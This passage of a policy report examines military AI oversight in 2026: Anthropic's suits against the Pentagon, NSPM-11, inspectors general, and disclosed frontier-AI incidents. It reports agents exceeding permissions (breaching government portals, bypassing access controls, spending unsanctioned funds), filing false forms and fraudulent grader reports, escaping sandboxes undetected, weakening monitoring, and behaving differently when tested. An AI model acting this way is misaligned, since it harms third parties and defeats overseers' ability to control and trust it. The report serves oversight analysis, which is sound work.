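Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined on 8 April to pause the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military technology during an active conflict. The two courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

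| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
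| Advance notice | Anthropic should have had it | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

During the litigation, the Pentagon stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch off a model in use and argued instead that the company might deliver a subverted update. It also conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its claim of danger rested only on its distrust of the company.

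The appeals court still found the argument about updates sufficient, because the Pentagon needs new versions and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three judges had gone further at the hearing in May, when they suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with distrust of the vendor, could justify the designation. Unpredictability alone would count equally against every AI supplier.

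The rulings interpret the statutes in compatible ways, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower statute. Their accounts of why the Pentagon acted are much harder to reconcile.

According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the surviving designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Judge Lin's ruling prevents most of the agencies that cut ties in February from enforcing the president's order. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for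 the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### Who should set the limits

The government argues that rules for the armed forces should come from the elected president and Congress, not from Amodei, whom no one elected. If every supplier could add its own bans, the rules of war would vary by supplier, and a commander might have to work out during an operation whether a contract allowed something that the law allowed. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

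The majority in the D.C. Circuit agreed that the president and the Secretary must balance the competing risks. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

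Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that it knew how its own models fail. It judged Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

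Anthropic also objected on principle, and Amodei wrote that it could not "in good conscience" agree. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The same restrictions had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic's expertise supports one of its limits better than the other. A developer may know more than its customer about whether a model can tell a soldier from a farmer, which is an engineering question whose answer may change as models improve. But it has no special authority to settle whether the law protects Americans well enough from mass surveillance, which is mostly a political question.

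But a supplier can refuse a sale without winning that argument. Nobody in the California case disputed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. The harder issue is whether the Pentagon can also label a vendor a security risk after it refuses. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If the majority's reading stands, a company can keep a safety term in a military contract only as long as the Pentagon tolerates it.

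### Withdrawing or retraining a model under NSPM-11

President Trump signed NSPM-11 in June 2026, while both cases were pending. Section 2(c) covers AI systems that personnel "depend on for their missions". It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

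The word "capability" makes this stricter than a ban on interference. A company that promised never to use a remote off switch would still not comply if the switch existed. The condition about approval may apply to all the verbs or only to "materially modify". The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* adopts the first reading, which would let a company disable a system if the government agreed. Under the second reading, no company could hold that power at all. The memorandum is addressed to agencies, so it affects a company only through the company's contract or the design of the system.

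Suppose a developer supplies an agency with a model that sorts intercepted messages. While testing the civilian version on its own servers, the developer discovers that the model hides mistakes from the people who check its work. The agency's copy probably does the same.

| What the developer could try | Position under the public text of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Warn the agency | Allowed, but not required |
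| Switch off the agency's copy | Agencies must prevent this, at least without approval; on a network like Claude Gov's it is already impossible |
| Replace it with a retrained model | Needs the government's approval |
| Refuse to supply further versions of the faulty model | Not clearly forbidden, but repeated refusals could cost the company its contracts |

There are good reasons to require approval. Developers cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace the old one, which could introduce new faults. A spy at the developer could also send a harmful update through the channel used for repairs. An agency may reasonably keep a flawed tool running overnight if switching it off would leave soldiers without warning of an attack.

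The agency alone decides, and the memorandum sets no deadline for its answer and requires no second opinion. The developer understands the fault but cannot examine the agency's copy of the model, and the agency, which can, may have nobody who would recognise the fault. A developer whose safety framework promised to withdraw or restrict such a model could keep that promise for its civilian customers but break it for the customer using the model on a classified network.

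The D.C. Circuit's decision adds a legal risk for developers that retrain a model to refuse tasks it performs dangerously. Such a change could fit the majority's description of manipulating a product to deny its function, even if the developer had good intentions. The court did not consider a safety repair, and the Pentagon would still have to decide that the risk justified excluding the company. A developer would be much safer seeking approval first than shipping the change unannounced.

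### Ending contracts under section 3(b)

Section 3(b) enforces these terms by requiring agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers work as a subcontractor. An agency can terminate for default, if the supplier failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. One refusal to supply a model would probably not amount to a repeated pattern, though the memorandum doesn't define the phrase.

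Agencies could use the same power to promote safety. The policies in section 2 also require AI to be reliable and controllable and forbid unlawful surveillance, so an agency could drop a supplier that kept delivering models that deceived their operators. NSPM-11 leaves it to the agencies to recognise such a pattern.

Agency heads may grant case-by-case waivers of up to one year where a relationship is necessary for national security, for example to test a model or share intelligence about threats. They must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, and cannot delegate the task. An agency must therefore produce more paperwork to keep using a disfavoured company's model than the public rules require to start using an untested one. The memorandum does not require agencies to send the reports to Congress or publish them.

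### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, AI companies made voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

In early December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set.

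The Accord's public terms do not appear to give these auditors access to classified work. A company cannot grant that access on its own, because an auditor would need both a security clearance and the agency's permission. Some large audit firms already hold clearances for government work. A specialist AI evaluator without a clearance could wait a long time for one, judging by Anthropic's 18 months of vetting.

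An auditor without access could still examine the civilian model that the company turns into its government version, and check whether the company tests that version before delivery. It could also ask who decides to remove safeguards and whether anyone has told the agency about known faults. It could not see what the model did on the classified network, or what changed after the agency trained its copy on secret data.

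## Inspectors general, legislatures, auditors and courts

Several US bodies already have a legal right to examine classified work, unlike the auditors whom companies hire under the White House Accord. They include inspectors general, congressional committees, Congress's audit office, the Pentagon's weapons testers, a privacy board and the courts. Apart from the agencies' internal directives, these bodies provide most of the oversight that remains for exempt programmes.

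### What the inspectors general can see

The inspector general of the intelligence community covers eighteen agencies and units with about 120,000 staff and contractors. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* gives this official direct access to all records on intelligence programmes and to the employees of agencies and contractors. An agency cannot refuse just because the material is classified. In the earlier example of a model that skipped long messages, the inspector general could lawfully demand the training records, the discarded messages and interviews with the engineers.

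In practice, getting the records is harder. The *Semiannual Report* (2026) of the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, which covers the six months to March 2026, describes "substantive delays" in obtaining information. The office has no direct technical access to most records outside the headquarters of the Director of National Intelligence, so it often has to ask the agency for them, sometimes through a unit led by the person under investigation. It also cannot subpoena government bodies, and it issued no subpoenas to anyone else in that period.

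The Defense Department's inspector general can subpoena witnesses as well as documents, so an AI company's engineers could have to testify. But the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* lets the defence secretary block an audit, investigation, subpoena or access to information on five subjects if national security requires it. The subjects include operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence and anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. Much exempt AI work would fall under at least one of them. The Director of National Intelligence has a similar power over the intelligence inspector general.

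These blocks resemble case-by-case exemptions, because a named official has to stop each inquiry individually and Congress must be told. The Director has seven days to give the intelligence committees reasons. At the Pentagon, the inspector general reports the block within thirty days, and the secretary then has another thirty to explain it.

Neither inspector general can order an agency to stop using a model. They can only recommend changes and report problems to the agency's head and to Congress.

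### Dismissals and vacancies

In January 2025 President Trump removed eighteen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's Robert Storch, without giving Congress the thirty days' notice required by law. Eight of them sued that February, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September that the dismissals broke the law but refused to reinstate anyone. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her reasoning that being unable to work for thirty days "is not irreparable harm". The president could have given notice and removed them a month later. The notice rule gives Congress time to object, but it does not stop a determined president from removing an inspector general.

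The eighteen did not include the inspectors general of the CIA and the intelligence community, who serve under separate statutes. The intelligence community still got a new inspector general, Christopher Fox, whom the Senate confirmed in autumn 2025. According to CBS News, Fox is a former aide to Tulsi Gabbard, who was Director of National Intelligence when he was confirmed.

The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) describes wider signs of weakness, including persistently high vacancies and reports of political appointees in management posts. One early analysis found that some offices published far fewer reports than usual in the first half of fiscal 2026. In autumn 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the inspectors general's coordinating council, and their shared website went offline for more than a month as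 a result. These findings cover the whole government, so they don't show how far defence and intelligence oversight has declined.

### The "urgent concern" channel

Employees of an intelligence agency or its contractors can report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general and ask for it to be sent to Congress. Urgent concerns include serious deficiencies in the operation of an intelligence activity. A report that an AI model hid its mistakes from analysts could qualify. A general complaint that an agency trains its models carelessly might not, because the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

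The inspector general has fourteen days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the Director has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If it does not, the employee may approach the committees directly, but only after telling the Director and obtaining security instructions. The statute sets no deadline for those instructions, and no court can review what the Director or the inspector general does.

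The Justice Department's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the Director of National Intelligence did not have to forward a complaint about a president's call with a foreign leader. In 2022 Congress strengthened the complaint process by giving the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

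That change helps whistleblowers only if the inspector general is independent. A complaint from May 2025 did not reach the "Gang of Eight", the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence, until February 2026, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The complaint concerned Gabbard, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard's hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers*. The then-acting inspector general had found one allegation not credible and could not assess the other. Fox later wrote that he would probably not treat such a complaint as an urgent concern, according to Newsday (2026), while the complainant's lawyer saw no justification for the delay. Outsiders cannot judge the complaint, but the nine-month delay was longer than many AI training runs.

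The office received seven urgent-concern complaints in the six months to March 2026 and sent none to Congress. It rejected one because the complainant's employer did not belong to or work for the intelligence community. An engineer at an AI company could face the same obstacle if the company had a contract with the Pentagon but none with an intelligence agency.

### Congress and its auditors

Congress is the only one of these overseers that can end a programme outright, by refusing to fund it or by banning it. Its intelligence committees have a statutory right to be kept informed of intelligence activities, including significant failures. But an agency can report only the failures it has noticed, and in the example nobody had noticed the skipped messages.

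The Pentagon also runs special access programmes, which limit access more tightly than ordinary classification does. It must report on them to Congress every year and generally wait thirty days after notifying the defence committees before it starts a new one. The secretary can leave details out of the annual report and give them only to the committees' senior members. If the Pentagon trained a frontier model in such a programme, a few legislators should know beforehand that the programme existed. The notice covers the programme's purpose and cost but need not include test results.

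Recent defence authorisation acts have added reporting requirements on AI. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about changes to Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The fiscal 2026 act ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and a steering committee on more advanced AI. The intelligence inspector general says its earlier work on AI at the Director's office prompted several provisions in that year's intelligence act.

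The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's audit office, and the president cannot dismiss its head at will. GAO can sue most agencies for records, but not for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It can therefore get records about a Pentagon logistics model more easily than records about an intelligence agency's surveillance tool. Agencies may also reject its advice. GAO made thirteen recommendations on weapons testing, including involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly during development. The Pentagon accepted seven fully and five in part.

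### The Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. A major weapon generally cannot enter full production until the director has reported the results to Congress. The office can therefore delay a weapon, but the Pentagon may still buy one that performed badly.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop functions that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives figures that add up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Part of that drop had ordinary causes, such as completed tests and cancelled programmes.

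Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year and a more efficient military, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The cuts affected areas that matter for AI. The office lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. It oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes. Its staff told GAO they now had to cover weapons outside their expertise. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but did not confirm any cases.

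GAO also asked Congress to consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee classified programmes, and more secure workspace for that work. The rule on full production would probably not apply to a frontier model that the Pentagon rents as a service, because such a model is not a major weapon.

### The privacy board and the courts

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect privacy and civil liberties. It can examine classified material and publish its conclusions, but it cannot stop a programme. In January 2025 President Trump removed its Democratic members, which left one Republican on the five-seat board. The Record reports that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue approved work.

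Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, won in a district court that May. The D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), and later put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case. In that case, the Court struck down the law that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The privacy board's members have a weaker claim than the commission's members did, because their statute contains no express protection. No final ruling in LeBlanc and Felten's case appears to be public.

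Unlike the other overseers, a court can order an agency to stop and can compensate a victim, but only if somebody sues. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that it was likely to reach them. A person whom the intelligence agency's tool had wrongly ranked would have the same problem. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews some surveillance in secret without waiting for a lawsuit. It rules on whom agencies may monitor and how they handle the data, but it does not test their software.

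A plaintiff who gets past that obstacle may still face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), began when a bomber crashed while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the Air Force's refusal without reading it. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment. A court could make the same mistake if it upheld the secrecy of a report on a faulty AI model without reading it.

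### Reviews of military AI

Inspectors general and GAO have reviewed military AI several times. The published reviews mostly concern policies, staff and data.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) is the broadest of these reviews. The inspectors set out to examine the AI office's policies and the AI it bought and built. According to their summary, they found enough wrong with the policies that they left the products for a possible later review. The AI office was behind schedule. ExecutiveGov reports that the inspectors recommended an implementation plan, performance measures and a clean-up of existing guidance. In June 2026, nineteen months later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) opened a new inquiry into outstanding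 recommendations from this and four other evaluations.

Two of those four come closer to intelligence work, but both are classified. One, from 2023, covers defence intelligence agencies' use of language technology. The other, from February 2026, is a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency integrated Palantir's Maven system. Inspectors may have tested the software thoroughly in both, but the public knows only the titles, the dates and that some recommendations remain open.

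In a second published review, according to MeriTalk, auditors checked the connections between Advana, the Pentagon's central data platform, and the 437 systems that feed it. They found that the AI office had not put several required controls in place. The Pentagon was already restructuring the platform. Such an audit could uncover corrupted training data but would not show what a model had learned from the data.

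FEDweek reports that GAO also found the Pentagon had not made anyone responsible for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department may therefore be unable to tell an overseer who understands a model.

### Britain and the Netherlands

Britain divides oversight of its intelligence agencies between politicians and judges. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see classified material, but ministers may withhold some of it and the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, leads a body whose judges must approve many surveillance warrants before they take effect and whose inspectors check the agencies afterwards. These judges also approve the agencies' use of large sets of personal data, including sets used to train AI. They can therefore intervene before training begins, but they assess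 whether the use of the data is necessary and proportionate, not how the model will behave.

In the Netherlands, one independent board must approve certain surveillance powers in advance, and another, the CTIVD, reviews what the intelligence services do. The CTIVD has direct access to the services' computer systems, while the US intelligence inspector general still lacks such access at most agencies. A temporary 2024 law lets the CTIVD halt some cyber operations. Because Dutch law requires the services to use trustworthy algorithmic models, the CTIVD has a better legal basis than its American counterparts for asking whether a model works properly.

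### Whether this oversight is stronger than the civilian kind

Defenders of the exemptions can argue that these bodies are more powerful than any civilian AI regulator in the United States. California receives summaries that developers write about their own models, whereas an inspector general can demand the underlying records and interview the people who wrote them. A congressional committee can cut off funding. Their staff hold security clearances, so secrecy alone is not a reason to deny them access.

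The argument is convincing as a comparison with California's oversight of private developers, but much less so with civilian agencies or the EU. Civilian agencies have inspectors general too. The Veterans Affairs inspector general could investigate the AI triage tool in the earlier example of a veterans' hospital. According to FedScoop, this office found that the department had given clinicians AI chat tools without proper safeguards, creating "risks for patient safety". Patients and journalists could read those findings, whereas the law does not expressly require the CIA's or the intelligence community's inspector general to publish such reports. In the EU, the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, a power that no US state regulator has.

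The American overseers can also mostly choose whether to use their powers. An inspector general does not have to investigate a model, whereas the hospital must complete its tests and impact assessment even if no one suspects a problem.

### Detecting misalignment during training

| Overseer | Approval before use | Reporting of incidents | Inspection by outsiders | Publication | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
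| Inspectors general | No | Receive complaints | Yes, unless the secretary or Director blocks it | Varies; often secret for intelligence | Can investigate a complaint, not compensate |
| Congressional committees | Can refuse funds or ban a programme | Receive reports of significant intelligence failures | Yes, through hearings and staff | Rarely | No |
| GAO | No | No | Yes, with limits on intelligence records | Usually | No |
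| Test office | Must report on major weapons before full production | No | Tests the weapons it oversees | Partly | No |
| Privacy board | No | No | No new projects without a quorum | Reports, when it has a quorum | No |
| Courts | Some surveillance only | No | Only evidence in a case | Usually, except for secrets | Yes, if the plaintiff can sue and prove the case |

These bodies would probably not detect misalignment in a model during training unless an insider told them about it. They would have to know that the training was under way, obtain saved versions of the model before it was finished, and have specialists who could test it for deception.

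The two inspectors general come closest in law, because their access covers training as well as use. But the intelligence inspector general's public report lists no AI review among current projects, and most of the office's open investigations concern alleged retaliation, misconduct and timesheet fraud. Auditors of the Director's office recommended, for accounting purposes, that it identify all its internal-use software. An inspector looking for models in development would need a similar list.

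Shortages of money and expertise are easier to fix than one would expect from the law. The intelligence inspector general's office already has statutory authority to hire outside experts, and it uses contractors for its annual review of information security. It could hire a cleared AI evaluator in the same way, if the Director did not block the inquiry and the agency supplied the model in time.

The test office knows how to look for failures under pressure, but it mostly examines weapons that are nearly finished. Congress could make independent testing a condition of funding a training run, but someone else would have to do the testing. The privacy board and the courts have neither the mandate nor the technical staff.

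An engineer on the training team is therefore the most likely source of a warning. If the engineer noticed that a model behaved well only when its monitoring software was running, and reported this as an urgent concern, the inspector general could demand the logs and have the model tested. If the engineer missed this behavior, or the inspector general decided that the concern was not urgent, the agency could finish training the model and deploy it.

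## What outside scrutiny has found in frontier AI, and what an exempt programme would lose

Since July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have published many accounts of AI agents doing things nobody had authorised. An exempt programme stands to lose a lot if outsiders found these problems or forced the companies to admit them, but it may lose much less if the companies found and published them unprompted.

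### Nineteen incidents at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then created a public page for such incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the page listed nineteen by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a government website blocked an internal model's request for data. The model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds, although its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. A separate AI model graded the work and did not consistently flag the behaviour. In another case, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In the latest incident, on 6 October, an automated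 grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

The breach of an Australian Medicare portal is the best documented, because a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
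| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after reviewing records of "billions" of runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 19 September | By about this date, the prime minister's office knows |

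OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia noticed the intrusion in the 83 days before the email. OpenAI found it by searching its own records, which an intelligence agency could also do. Outsiders mattered after the disclosure, which led to a government taskforce and a rapid review and strengthened the case for an AI safety law that the government plans to introduce in 2027.

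### False forms on government websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data restricted by a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. It briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the agencies publicly.

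Some of the recipients identified themselves. A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that an Anthropic model had submitted twenty visa applications through the department's public form. The department processed none of them. Philadelphia police said they received a false homicide tip from one of the company's models.

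The White House's AI task force responded that notifying the government of such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. It did not say what would happen to a company that failed to do so. It also put no duty on agencies that run AI models themselves, although the Director of National Intelligence helped deliver the message to Anthropic, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael co-chairs the task force.

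### Reviews by outside researchers

Developers found most of these incidents themselves. Outside researchers have been more useful in checking whether the developers' searches and monitoring systems work.

Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude broke into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's own staff found the fourth case, but they might have missed it for longer if they had not been preparing for METR's review.

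The Hugging Face hack also had outside investigators: two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack over several days. The investigators had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but the company invited them back twice because the first data had limitations. Their access depended on OpenAI's cooperation throughout.

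Researchers from METR and Redwood later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). This is the best evidence in this section that outside testing adds something. A company that relies on a monitoring system to find incidents cannot use those incidents to measure what the system misses.

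Such reviews are still rare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines what developers publish about whether a model's written reasoning is a reliable guide to its behaviour. It concludes that the disclosures rest largely on the developers' own evaluations and recommends an audit by people with deeper access.

### A model that suspects a test

AISI tests some models before release. In 96 percent of runs in one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. AISI published the result in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives many of the figures.

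Suspecting a test is not misbehaviour, and the 96 percent figure does not measure whether the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, or by how much.

AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

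An outside tester can also compare competitors' models. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do more without writing leaves less reasoning for a monitor to read. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

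Anthropic itself reports that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, signs inside Mythos 5.2 linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not conflict. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The objection is reasonable, and nobody outside Anthropic could have made it if the company had kept the number secret.

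### Who had to disclose

| Case | Who found the problem, and with what access | How it became public | Required or voluntary | In a classified programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nineteen incidents | OpenAI, from its own records | OpenAI's disclosure page | Apparently voluntary | Staff could still search the records, but could not publish |
| Medicare breach, one of the nineteen | OpenAI, from its own records | OpenAI's disclosure; later, documents released in parliament | OpenAI's notice was apparently voluntary; the minister acted on a senator's request | A legislative committee might learn of it in secret |
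| Claude's actions on real websites | Anthropic, from evaluations and internal use | Anthropic's report and statements by recipients | Voluntary at the time; the White House now demands notice but names no penalty | The agency running the model might tell those affected, but could withhold the cause |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring | METR and Redwood researchers, with access inside the company | METR's report | Voluntary | Only with clearances and the agency's permission |
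| Mythos 5.2's awareness of tests | AISI, with a pre-release model | AISI's post and paper | Apparently voluntary | A cleared government tester could repeat the test, probably without publishing |

Existing AI law would have required little of this. A breach like the Medicare one would probably not count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. If the law's fifteen-day deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the breach about two weeks earlier than it did, but the deadline would not have shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to find it.

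### Reasons to expect a small loss

Defenders of the exemptions can therefore argue that lifting legal duties removes little, since these disclosures did not depend on them. That is largely right for an exempt programme whose work is unclassified. If the Pentagon used a model to plan deliveries on an ordinary network, the developer could still publish what it knew about the model's faults unless its contract forbade it.

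Classified work is different because secrecy law prohibits disclosures that would otherwise be voluntary. An Anthropic employee can propose a public report on false visa applications. An employee with a clearance who published a similar report about a classified system could go to prison. In these cases, classification would remove more outside scrutiny than the exemption would. The exemption's effect could grow as civilian law adds duties, because there would be more duties for it to remove.

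Secure facilities also prevent some failures. All four break-ins that Anthropic described in September happened because a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. The Medicare agent also needed a live connection. On a properly isolated network, none of these agents could have reached an outside system, and a thief would have more trouble copying the model. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which brings its civilian practice closer to that of a classified laboratory.

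Isolation could have kept the grader's fraudulent reports from leaving the network, but it would not have stopped the grader from writing them. 凤凰网 also mentions OpenAI agents that tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Agents can do that on any network, including an isolated one, if they have access to the records.

Governments can also investigate their own mistakes. In a July 2026 test, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Before resuming them, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reassessed their design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment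 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) credits the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, with helping. Intelligence officials can therefore help fix such problems thoroughly and publicly, but AISI belongs to a civilian science department and was free to publish.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires tougher trials than most civilian products face, but a model that recognises a test could still undermine them. Testers would need to know how often the model identifies a situation as a test and whether it then acts differently.

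No one outside government can compare the failure rates of civilian and classified programmes, because agencies rarely publish failures in classified work. The civilian counts are also a poor baseline, because they depend on how hard each company searches and what it chooses to publish. OpenAI's nineteen cases do not show that its models are worse than those of a company that has published none. The cases also do not prove that publication made anyone safer, since OpenAI might have tightened its controls even if it had published nothing.

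### What would remain and what would go

Suppose an intelligence agency trains its own version of a commercial model on an isolated network. During training, an automated grader approves reports in which the model has invented its sources.

The agency could search its records for such cases, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. An inspector general could read the results, and the developer would already have tested the original model. The agency could also learn from civilian research. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined why the model attacked real people in AISI's test. In simulated repetitions, it often reasoned without good grounds that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results,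 so the agency would have reason to check its own version for the same problem.
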